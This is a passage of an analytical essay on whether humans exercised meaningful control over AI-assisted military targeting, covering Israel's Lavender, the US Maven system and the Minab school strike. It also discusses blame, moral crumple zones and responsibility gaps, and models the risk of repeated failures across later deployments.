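A check's weakness does not by itself mean that an army should remove it. In the original example, software alone causes 100 wrong attacks, and a reviewer who catches 10 per cent of its errors reduces them to 90. If she can only refuse targets, she cannot add wrong attacks, but she may refuse lawful targets, and the delay may endanger soldiers who need support. If she rejected 5 per cent of the 900 correct recommendations, the army would lose 45 lawful attacks to avoid 10 wrong ones. Many people would accept that exchange, but an army defending itself against incoming missiles might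 not.

People who can start an attack on their own judgement can add errors that the machine did not make. One of Heller's examples of too little trust in a machine is the American warship Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after its crew ignored correct information from the ship's computer that the airliner was climbing. That case is a good argument against letting a frightened crew override accurate data in order to fire, but a much weaker one against letting a person call off an attack.

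Certification also requires more evidence than Heller's contrast between calm planners and stressed operators might suggest. Once the army stops assuming that its reviewer catches 90 per cent of errors, it needs roughly 270 clean trials instead of 30. The people who judge those trials may have more time than an operator, but they work under pressure from colleagues and superiors. Heller warns that groupthink is strongest in close-knit groups with strong leaders, and the request to release Patriot's new software largely left out the problems with training and human performance. Even an honestly issued certificate could not show that anyone controlled a particular attack, so an army that relied on it would have to stop claiming that someone did.

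## What is known about human approval of machine-generated targets in Gaza and Iran?

Israel's Lavender and the American Maven Smart System are probably the best-known targeting programs of recent wars, and neither can fire a weapon. Lavender helped the Israeli army find people to attack in Gaza. Maven helped US Central Command choose targets in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Because a person formally decides on each attack, both count as decision-support systems and fall outside the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quoted in an AFP report carried by Gulf News, calls their agenda "very narrow" because it leaves out much military AI, particularly software that generates targets.

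A formal decision can be real or in name only. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, points out in *The End of the Loop* that the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify how much the human has to contribute. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop the phrase and apply meaningful human control to developing targets as well as to attacks.

One of the five conditions for effective control, the ability to stop an attack, is easier to meet with target-generating software than with an autonomous drone. A reviewer can withhold approval, while a drone operator needs a working abort signal. The disputes about Gaza and Iran are therefore about what reviewers knew, how well they understood the software, how long they had and whether they were free to refuse.

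### What six officers said about Lavender

Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published in the magazine +972, is the best-known account of how officers used the program. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Progressive Hub's reprint, all six had served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

According to the officers, whose account Fortune (2024) summarises, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they matched from a set list. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. The officers said that Israeli intelligence knew the program was only 90 per cent accurate in identifying militants. If that means one in ten people listed as targets was not a militant, a list of 37,000 included about 3,700 such people.

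According to a passage excerpted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers "sweeping approval" early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the program had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

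The content of this check is a more serious problem than its length. The reviewer confirmed only that the target was a man, so the check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but no man. Fortune mentions that the program's dataset included some civil defence workers. If Lavender mistook a male civil defence worker for a militant, the check would miss the error even if the reviewer spent ten minutes on it.

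These are serious allegations from people who were there, but outsiders cannot easily test them, and Fortune could not verify them. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of a personal habit, not an average for the army. The officers may also have worked in units that checked less than others did, and their accounts of the early stages of the war may not hold for later ones.

### The Israeli reply

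The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that Lavender chooses targets. IDF (2024), a statement last updated in October 2026, describes it as a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". According to the statement, an analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to attack, after an assessment of that particular strike. The IDF also says that a person's presence in the database cannot be the sole basis for targeting him.

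Almost all of this concerns rules. The army does not say how long analysts spent on a target, how many of Lavender's suggestions they rejected or how often they were wrong. A rule can be in force while officers ignore it or their superiors waive it, which means much of what both sides say could be true. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts "at least partially consonant" and says the real issue is whether anyone did a second analysis after the machine's initial one.

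The officers and the army contradict each other about whether Lavender's lists could be adopted without checking the underlying intelligence. The officers say the army allowed this, while the army says its regulations required analysts to examine the intelligence. The instructions that units received in the first weeks of the war would do much to settle the disagreement.

The army's three approval stages would be strong protection only if the intelligence officer and the commander each looked at the evidence, not just the analyst's conclusion.

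### Where "1,000 targets a day" comes from

Rickli told AFP that in the Iran war the Americans "engaged as many as 1,000 targets per day". The best source for the number is General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At a briefing on 2 March, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), he said US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. He counted Israel's attacks separately.

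"As many as 1,000" is accurate for the opening day but misleading as a usual rate, because the pace then fell sharply. Central Command reported more than 1,250 targets in the first 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. If both figures are roughly right, the second day added only about 250. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives a total of about 6,000, an average of roughly 460 a day. By the 38th day the total had passed 13,000, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

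None of these counts shows how many targets the software proposed. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the Washington Post's sources as saying that Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, "suggested hundreds of targets" and ranked them by importance. People may have chosen many of the other targets long before.

### How much time did reviewers have?

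Whether people could have checked the targets properly depends on the daily total, how long a check takes and how many people do it. Critics often cite the total as proof that nobody could have. If one person reviews each target, 1,000 targets take 250 hours of work at 15 minutes each, or about 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each.

Twenty-one people could do 250 hours of work in one 12-hour shift, which is not much for a large headquarters. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If each cell spent a 12-hour shift only on reviewing 1,000 targets, the 20 people could give each target about 14 minutes of staff time, and the 2,000 could give it 24 hours.

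Maven's supporters would say that this comparison exaggerates the loss, because most of those 24 hours would have gone on collecting data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that, before such software, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering information and 3 per cent analysing it. By those figures, 2,000 people would do as much analysis as 60 people who did nothing else, so a cell of 20 whose software did all the gathering would still have only a third of the old cell's time for analysis. Cukor's percentages are rough, and the analysts may not have needed all that time. But matching the old cell's output does not show that the new one makes as few mistakes, so CSIS's view that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor" needs other evidence.

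Reviewers may also have checked the targets before the war. Caine said the first strikes resulted from months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets. One person could complete 250 hours of review in 30 days by working little more than eight hours a day. But even a careful review goes out of date if someone later builds a school on the site.

Review time also depends on how many people check each target separately. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each spend 15 minutes on every target, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 750 hours of work in total. If all three approve the list together in one meeting, they may need only an hour or two.

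Spending 20 seconds checking each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list would take about 206 hours. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 9,250 hours, which 20 people working 12-hour shifts could finish in about 39 days. The evidence that the reviews were hasty is therefore what the officers said, since the length of the list does not prove it.

### What officials said about approval in Iran

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, made the clearest official claim of human control on 11 March. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", he said in a video, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He also said that AI tools could cut the time some processes take from hours or days to seconds, but he did not name the tools or the processes. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, which builds Maven,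 declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war.

Nobody seems to dispute that people gave the final approval. But Cooper's statement would be true even if a commander had signed a list without reading it.

Other remarks are relevant to whether officers felt free to refuse a target. Caine quoted President Trump's order to begin the war, which included the words "No aborts". At the same briefing, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement". These words may have discouraged caution, but they are weak evidence about officers' authority to refuse a target, because Trump was approving the whole operation and an officer might still have been able to remove one building from the list.

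### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. It was one of the worst attacks of the war, and more is known about its targeting process than about any other attack's. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) carries a Bloomberg investigation in which unnamed officials describe the findings of the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

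According to these officials, American intelligence had identified the site years earlier as a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, walls separated the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noted changes to the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. Staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

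People, not Maven, made the original mistake. They had classified the site and failed to correct the entry, and a planner working by hand from the same database could also have put the school on the list. The officials complained that some staff at Central Command relied too much on the software and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. After the attack, Palantir added a function to Maven that looks for such faults.

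Trump's administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which also left planners less time to settle the targets. Staff used to need hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and with Maven much of this work took several minutes. Lawyers and commanders normally review targets after the lists are prepared, so that figure does not show how long the person who approved the school had to decide.

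Nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team reviewed the site either. Hegseth had cut the team from ten people to one. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

According to the Los Angeles Times, UN investigators concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check what it was attacking. If they are right, the armed forces as a whole could have discovered the mistake. But the officer who approved the attack may not have been able to, if the file showed only a Revolutionary Guard site and gave no reason to ask for new pictures.

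It is unclear what the pictures in that file showed. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, since a picture taken in 2019 should have shown the same pitch and markings. The officials' images may have been older than reported or not detailed enough, or somebody may have misread images that did show the school. In that last case, the reviewers had the information they needed and failed for another reason, perhaps haste.

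The United States has published no account of who approved the target in the Iran school strike, what that person saw or how long the decision took. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic, still listed the causes of the school strike as undisclosed.

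### Verdicts on each condition

The claims to assess are that humans had meaningful control over attacks on people Lavender marked early in the Gaza war, and over the attack on the school in Minab.

| Condition | Lavender, early in the war | Minab | Record that could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Not established | Contradicted, on the officials' account | The target file as the approver saw it, with the dates of the images |
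| Understanding of the software | Not established | Not established | Training material, and tests in which reviewers had to find planted errors |
| Time to judge | Not established | Not established | Logs of when reviewers opened and approved each file |
| Authority to refuse | Not established | Not established | Refused targets, and what happened to those who refused |
| Means to stop the attack | Supported | Supported, until launch | Evidence that an attack went ahead without approval |

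The evidence on Lavender leans against the army's account, because first-hand descriptions of what officers did count for more than a description of what the rules required. But an assessor has to rely on six people whom nobody outside the magazine can question. The verdicts on information and time would change to "contradicted" if a log confirmed that reviewers typically spent 20 seconds on a file and opened nothing that could show whether a man was a militant. The critics' broader claim, that human review in Gaza was generally a rubber stamp, is not established either.

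In Minab, the failure of the information condition is enough to contradict the claim of meaningful control. Even an approver who was free to refuse and had plenty of time would have been judging a Revolutionary Guard base that was no longer on the site. Her ability to ask for a new image would be a good argument that she had control if she had reason to doubt the file. If she had seen the 2019 note or a picture of the playground, the verdict on information would change to "supported", and she would seem much more responsible for the failure. The verdict on understanding is only "not established" because she may not have been among the staff who expected Maven to find stale intelligence.

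Cooper's statement supports the claim that people formally approved the other 13,000 or so targets in Iran, but it does not establish that they had effective control. The Minab strike does not show that those other approvals were nominal. It received so much attention because it went terribly wrong, so it is a poor guide to how often reviewers had bad information. A random sample of target files would be a much better guide.

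Some of the missing evidence about Minab probably exists. Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. In October, a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing, and the 30 days will not begin as long as the Pentagon maintains this.

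## Who is held responsible when the person in the loop lacked power?

The officer who approved the attack on the school in Minab may have seen a file that showed only a Revolutionary Guard base. If so, it would be hard to blame her for the children's deaths. People usually blame someone for an outcome only if they knew what they were doing, or should have known, and could have acted differently. Philosophers call these the knowledge and control conditions.

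An official statement such as "A trained operator reviewed and approved the target" suggests that the operator knew what the target was and could have refused it. But the statement would be equally true of someone who saw an out-of-date picture and had two seconds to decide. Unless the evidence establishes that she had effective control, it does not establish that she deserves blame for the outcome. A government may only want to reassure the public, but after a wrong attack many people will take its claim as a reason to blame the operator.

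### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system's reputation, while the nearest operator takes the blame.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators had to infer the water level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish draws attention to the control room's design and to managers who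 had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

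Elish also explains how certification can settle in advance who will take the blame. Under the rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, officially only the pilot can have failed. An army could do the same by certifying a drone because its operator always gets ten seconds to decide. Every wrong attack would then count as the operator's mistake.

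Elish does not clear these operators of all blame. She writes that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. A person in a moral crumple zone may deserve some blame but receive far more than their share. The operator does not always take the blame, though. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered, and the press blamed the computer. That coverage came almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

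Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often people are blamed for outcomes they had little power to control. She also writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. The reprimand that an Army board recommended for the Patriot tactical director in 2003 would be a military example of such blame, if Hawley is right that the director had no good reason to abort.

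### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The best account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been, so it never predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold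 off hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. If it could no longer avoid the collision after that second, it would not brake hard just to soften the impact, and Uber relied on the operator to do so.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests and had removed the second operator from its cars. It had cameras that could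 show whether operators were paying attention, but rarely checked the recordings.

In March 2019, a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. That November, prosecutors had still not decided whether to charge the driver, Vasquez, according to Arizona Public Radio (2019). A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and prosecutors charged nobody else. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

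Vasquez had more power to intervene than the operator in the lorry case. She had a brake pedal, permission to use it and, if she had been watching, probably enough time. In *Death By Uber 4*, an analysis of the crash, the consultant Marc Green argues that 72 routine trips round the test route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and he finds it inexplicable that the NTSB still named her as the probable cause. His argument is a better excuse for a wandering mind than for watching a show. But Uber could have foreseen that some operators would pick up their phones if it left them alone in a car that nearly always drove itself. The NTSB does not assign blame, so its "probable cause" is not a finding of guilt, and its investigation concentrated on Uber's safety culture. The outcome is a moral crumple zone because several parties contributed to Herzberg's death but only the operator has been convicted.

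### Responsibility gaps

Elish is concerned that people blame the wrong person. The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow argued that in some cases it may not be fair to blame anyone. Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that keep learning while in use. He argued that if neither the maker nor the user can predict what such a machine will do, neither can fairly be held responsible for it.

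Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. As Kevin Schieman summarises it in *The Soldier's Share*, if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, nobody could justly hold the engineers, the commander or the machine accountable. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for unjust killing.

In the lorry case, the operator would be in a moral crumple zone if the public blamed her when it could fairly have blamed whoever gave her two drones. There would be a responsibility gap if everyone had acted reasonably and the drone had done something nobody could have foreseen. The same attack can involve both, because people may respond to a responsibility gap by blaming the operator. An official claim that she was in control makes this easier.

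Schieman thinks Sparrow's gap does not exist. He argues that weapons without moral understanding are tools, and people answer for how they use tools. His example is Captor, an American naval mine of the late 1970s that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. The mine could not judge whether an attack was justified, so the navy was responsible for where and when it laid the mines. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, agrees that people remain responsible, because a weapon acts only within the limits of its programming. But he points out that people would then have to take the blame for decisions they could neither control nor predict, which he considers a reason not to use such weapons.

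Bellaby is right that it would be unfair to blame someone for a particular death she could not have foreseen, but it seems fair to blame her for deciding to use a weapon she knew was unpredictable. This leaves a much smaller responsibility gap than Sparrow's, though some gap remains because her decision may have been reasonable given what she knew.

### One strike, five people

Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines a drone that gives its operator fifteen seconds to approve a strike. The drone attacks while he is still deciding and kills six civilians. She argues that asking only whether the operator was in control would be a mistake, because developers and planners had already made decisions that shaped the attack.

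An investigator could trace the attack on the farm lorry in the same way. Suppose the designer set the drone to attack unless someone stopped it. The tester ran all two hundred abort tests with one drone at a time. An official read the results and certified that operators could stop any attack. The commander relied on that certificate when she gave each operator two drones.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed | What they may be answerable for |
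|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | That two alerts had arrived together; what was on the lorry, but only after the last moment to abort | The attack on the army truck; the attack on the lorry only by aborting it unseen | How she used her ten seconds |
| Commander | That each operator had two drones, and that both might find targets at once | The number of drones per operator, the search area and the hours | Overloading the operator |
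| Designer | That the drone would attack if nobody responded | The default, or the length of the warning | A design that turns a missed alert into an attack |
| Tester | That no test had included two alerts at once | The test plan, or at least the wording of the report | Leaving this limit out of the report |
| Approving official | What the test report contained | The certificate, which could have allowed only one drone per operator | Certifying more than the tests had shown |

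Each of them has a possible excuse. The designer may have expected every operator to have one drone, and the tester may have followed someone else's plan. The official saw two hundred successes, and the commander had a certificate. If all these excuses hold, each person made at most a small mistake that doesn't seem serious enough to justify blame for the deaths. Writers on technology call this the problem of many hands. It can produce a responsibility gap even when the weapon is simple and entirely predictable.

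Some of the excuses may fail once investigators learn who knew what. Anyone who knew that operators would have two drones, and that the tests had used only one, could have seen the danger. Dated emails and test plans could show who knew this. The certificate itself did harm by reassuring the commander before the attack and making the operator look guilty afterwards.

Finding one of them responsible would not show that anyone controlled the attack. Trabucco treats responsibility and control as separate questions, since assigning responsibility after an attack does not change how the weapon behaved during it.

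### What criminal law requires

A criminal conviction requires more than moral blame. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a person is normally guilty only if she acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, she must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted this phrase as virtual certainty, so knowing that there is a risk is not enough. The operator would not be guilty of a war crime, because she did not mean to kill the people on the lorry and learned that they were there only when she could no longer save them.

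The commander meant to attack army trucks. Suppose she knew that the drone picked a civilian vehicle in 2 per cent of attacks. Before any one attack, she would have known of only a small risk. Over 200 attacks, however, the probability of at least one such error is about 98 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), if the errors are independent. It is unclear whether a court would treat this as knowledge that civilians would die, since commanders of ordinary bombing campaigns can also expect some mistakes. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower standard in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, which accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who ignored a known error rate would be much more likely to be guilty under that standard.

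Article 28 of the Rome Statute deals with commanders separately. A military commander is liable for crimes by forces under her effective command and control if she knew, or should have known, that they were committing the crimes or about to. She is liable only if she also failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for prosecution. The idea goes back to the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for failing to prevent atrocities by his troops in the Philippines.

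Schieman uses this tradition to answer Sparrow. He compares an autonomous weapon to an American soldier in Iraq who told a psychiatrist and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and later murdered a family. The soldier's guilt did not excuse the superiors who kept him on duty. Schieman thinks commanders must likewise judge whether a weapon is fit for the task they give it.

The comparison is persuasive as an account of moral responsibility, but it is hard to fit into Article 28. That article requires a crime by the commander's forces, and the passage Schieman quotes from Additional Protocol I refers to a breach by a subordinate. The soldier in Iraq committed murder, but a drone cannot commit a crime and the operator in the lorry case did not commit one. The commander would therefore have no subordinate's crime to answer for, however careless she had been. National law may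 go further, through offences such as manslaughter or neglect of duty.

### Why a state can be responsible when nobody is guilty

A state can break international law even if none of its soldiers is guilty of a crime. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The articles do not generally require proof of a guilty mind, although particular obligations may. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". The victims' families would not have to work out which of the five people was most at fault.

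They would still have to show a breach. The deaths on the lorry would not prove one, because the duty to verify targets requires only what is feasible. But the army could feasibly have given each operator one drone, which is a good argument that it did not do enough. If the UN investigators are right about Minab, the United States failed in this duty even if the officer who approved the target could not have discovered the mistake.

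State responsibility leads to reparation rather than punishment, and few courts can hear a case against a state without its consent. It does have one advantage for operators, though, because a government that accepts responsibility for a wrong attack can compensate the victims without first finding a soldier to blame.

### Operators who accept the role

Agreeing to answer for their drones' attacks does not give operators more time, even if they knew what the job involved, as an army might argue. A lifeguard may be foolish to agree to watch two swimming pools at once, but she still cannot see both. Agreeing to a job does create duties, such as staying alert and learning how the weapon works. However, soldiers have less freedom than most workers to turn down a task.

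An operator's own feeling of responsibility is not good evidence that she had control either. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. In each one, participants watched a video and then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the available actions. The screen always listed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out those it classified as unsafe. Depending on the group, participants could select six, four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one crash.

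Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible than those in the other groups. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. They did better at avoiding crashes, because the one action they could choose was correct in the first nine rounds. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two, four or six actions. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. According to the abstract, blame of the AI did not vary between groups, but the results show a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six.

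Participants with several actions to choose from felt more responsible, although none of those actions could have prevented the final crash. One interpretation is that the mere appearance of a choice makes people feel responsible. But these participants had also made more mistakes in the earlier rounds, and they rated their responsibility only at the end, so they may have been thinking of crashes they had caused. The experiment does not test Elish's idea, because it did not measure how much other people would blame the participants. Faas and colleagues do share one of her concerns, warning that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which give the operator something to click but no way to prevent harm.

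### Responsibility through limits set beforehand

Even when commanders will not be able to stop an attack, they can influence it by limiting where, when and against what a weapon may act. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that these limits can be enough for both responsibility and meaningful human control. He describes an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. Wood compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier cannot control where the fragments go, but he is responsible for throwing the grenade.

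The same approach would have helped in the lorry case. Suppose farm lorries make up 5 per cent of the vehicles the drone would attack in an area by day and 0.1 per cent by night. Without a working human check, 200 attacks by day would hit about ten farm lorries, and 200 by night would probably hit none. A commander who knew these figures and chose daytime without a pressing reason would be responsible for the extra deaths, even though she could not have known which lorries the drone would find.

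Wood's argument about responsibility is good, but a commander who sets limits still does not control each attack that follows. An army that relies on this argument should therefore claim only to have limited the risk.

Wood also assumes that commanders act in good faith and understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it may do, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. An army that has never measured how often its drone mistakes lorries for army trucks does not meet these conditions.

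Commanders may object that it is unfair to blame them for errors in a weapon that others designed and approved. Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden. His reply is reasonable if the commander had grounds for doubt or could have asked for better tests. But if the test report was misleading and she had no reason to question it, blaming her would only make her the moral crumple zone in place of a subordinate.

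### When the operator is still to blame

An operator with effective control can misuse it. Suppose only one drone had found a target, and the operator had ten seconds to look at a clear picture of the farm workers. If she approved the attack without looking, she would be to blame for their deaths. An exhausting shift or pressure from her superiors might reduce her blame, and her superiors would deserve some blame too. Finding one person at fault does not clear the others, because blame is not a fixed amount divided among them.

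The operator could also be to blame for her own lack of power. If she had been watching a film when the alert arrived, she might have looked up too late to stop the attack. Her own earlier choice would then have left her with only nominal control. The strongest argument against Vasquez is that she lost control in the same way.

In the original case, the operator had about one second left for the lorry after she finished with the truck, and she could have aborted the attack in that time without seeing the picture. If the army had ordered operators to abort every attack they had not checked, she would have disobeyed that order, although few people would blame her much for missing a one-second deadline. The army had instead told operators to look at every picture, and had accepted a drone that attacked when they could not look.

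Wood thinks people who merely defer to targeting software have stopped making moral choices, even if they approve every strike. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, the commanders who allowed such brief checks bear much of the responsibility. But an officer who knew about the errors, had time to check more carefully and chose not to would also be to blame.

Operators may also know in advance that a check does not work. If an operator had noticed on earlier nights that she could not handle two alerts at once, but still recorded that she had examined both pictures, she would be to blame for the false record. She might share some blame for later deaths, because the record helped to hide the danger. If she had reported the problem and the commander had told her to carry on, the commander could no longer rely on the certificate. Investigators should therefore look for earlier complaints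 before they judge the operator. If they investigate only her, they may leave the same fault in place for the next deployment.

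## How does an unsupported claim carry a failure into later deployments?

Suppose investigators from the army with the invented drones accept the spokesman's statement that a person controlled the attack on the farm lorry. They then assume the operator could have stopped the attack and ask why she didn't. They find a working abort button, a picture that reached her console and an order to look at it, so they record the incident as operator error. The army retrains its operators but doesn't change the drone, which still attacks unless someone stops it, or the rule that gives each operator two drones. When another brigade asks for the drone, the approving official sees the original certificate and one accident whose cause the army has apparently dealt with, so he approves the drone on the same terms.

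The operator had no time to stop the attack. Every step would be reasonable if there had been time, because an operator who had time to look at a picture and ignored it may well need more training. The approving official is unlikely to find out that there was no time, because he reads the investigators' conclusion and not the timings behind it.

An unsupported claim of control does not always carry a failure into later deployments. An investigator who checks the timings may find the problem whatever the spokesman has said. An army may also keep a bad design because a new one would cost too much or take too long in wartime, in which case it would have kept the design even if it had admitted that nobody controlled the attack. Critics who blame the claim for a later failure need evidence that the army would otherwise have acted differently. Minutes of a meeting that rejected a redesign because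 "the operator was at fault" would be good evidence.

### New settings and lost data

A weapon can also fail in a later deployment because the army has taken it somewhere new. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, explains that the probability of failure depends on the environment as well as the machine. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the vehicles the drone would attack in a desert is civilian, compared with one in 20 in a farming district. The same software would pick fifty times as many civilian vehicles in the farming district, even if everyone had described the desert deployment honestly. The army could have prevented this by testing the drone in farming country first.

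Sometimes investigators cannot find the cause of a failure because the data are gone. If the drone's memory burned up and the army did not record its operators' screens, even open-minded investigators may never learn that two alerts arrived together. A better recorder would help, but an army that thinks it already knows the cause has little reason to pay for one, so an unsupported claim can make the loss of data more likely.

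These problems often overlap, but they need different fixes. Adding a recorder does not stop a drone from attacking by default, and a redesign based on desert flights may not work on a farm.

### How much retraining and redesign reduce the risk

Suppose that in each deployment there is a 10 per cent chance that both of an operator's drones find targets at once and one of them kills civilians before she can look. Retraining helps her to judge pictures faster and removes a fifth of the risk, which leaves 8 per cent. A redesigned drone that turns away unless someone confirms the target removes nine tenths, which leaves 1 per cent. If the deployments are independent and each carries a risk *p*, then:

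chance of at least one recurrence in *n* deployments = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Remedy | Risk per deployment | At least one recurrence in 5 deployments | At least one recurrence in 50 deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 41% | 99% |
| Retraining | 8% | 34% | 98% |
| Redesign | 1% | 5% | 39% |

Retraining is still worth doing while the army waits for the new drone. In reality, a good course might remove more than a fifth of the risk, and a poor redesign might remove very little. But a remedy aimed at the operator has a limited effect if she was not the main cause of the failure.

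The army cannot learn from a few deployments whether the retraining worked. The chance of five deployments without a recurrence is 66 per cent with retraining and 59 per cent without it. An official who sees five such deployments therefore has almost no evidence that retraining reduced the risk, but he may easily believe that it solved the problem and say so in the next approval.

The deployments may not be independent either. Scharre warns that if many autonomous weapons of the same type share a fault, they could all fail at once. Fifty drones might work well for months until the enemy tries a new kind of jamming, and then all attack the wrong targets on the same night. The army would have had no earlier accident to learn from.

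### The Boeing 737 MAX

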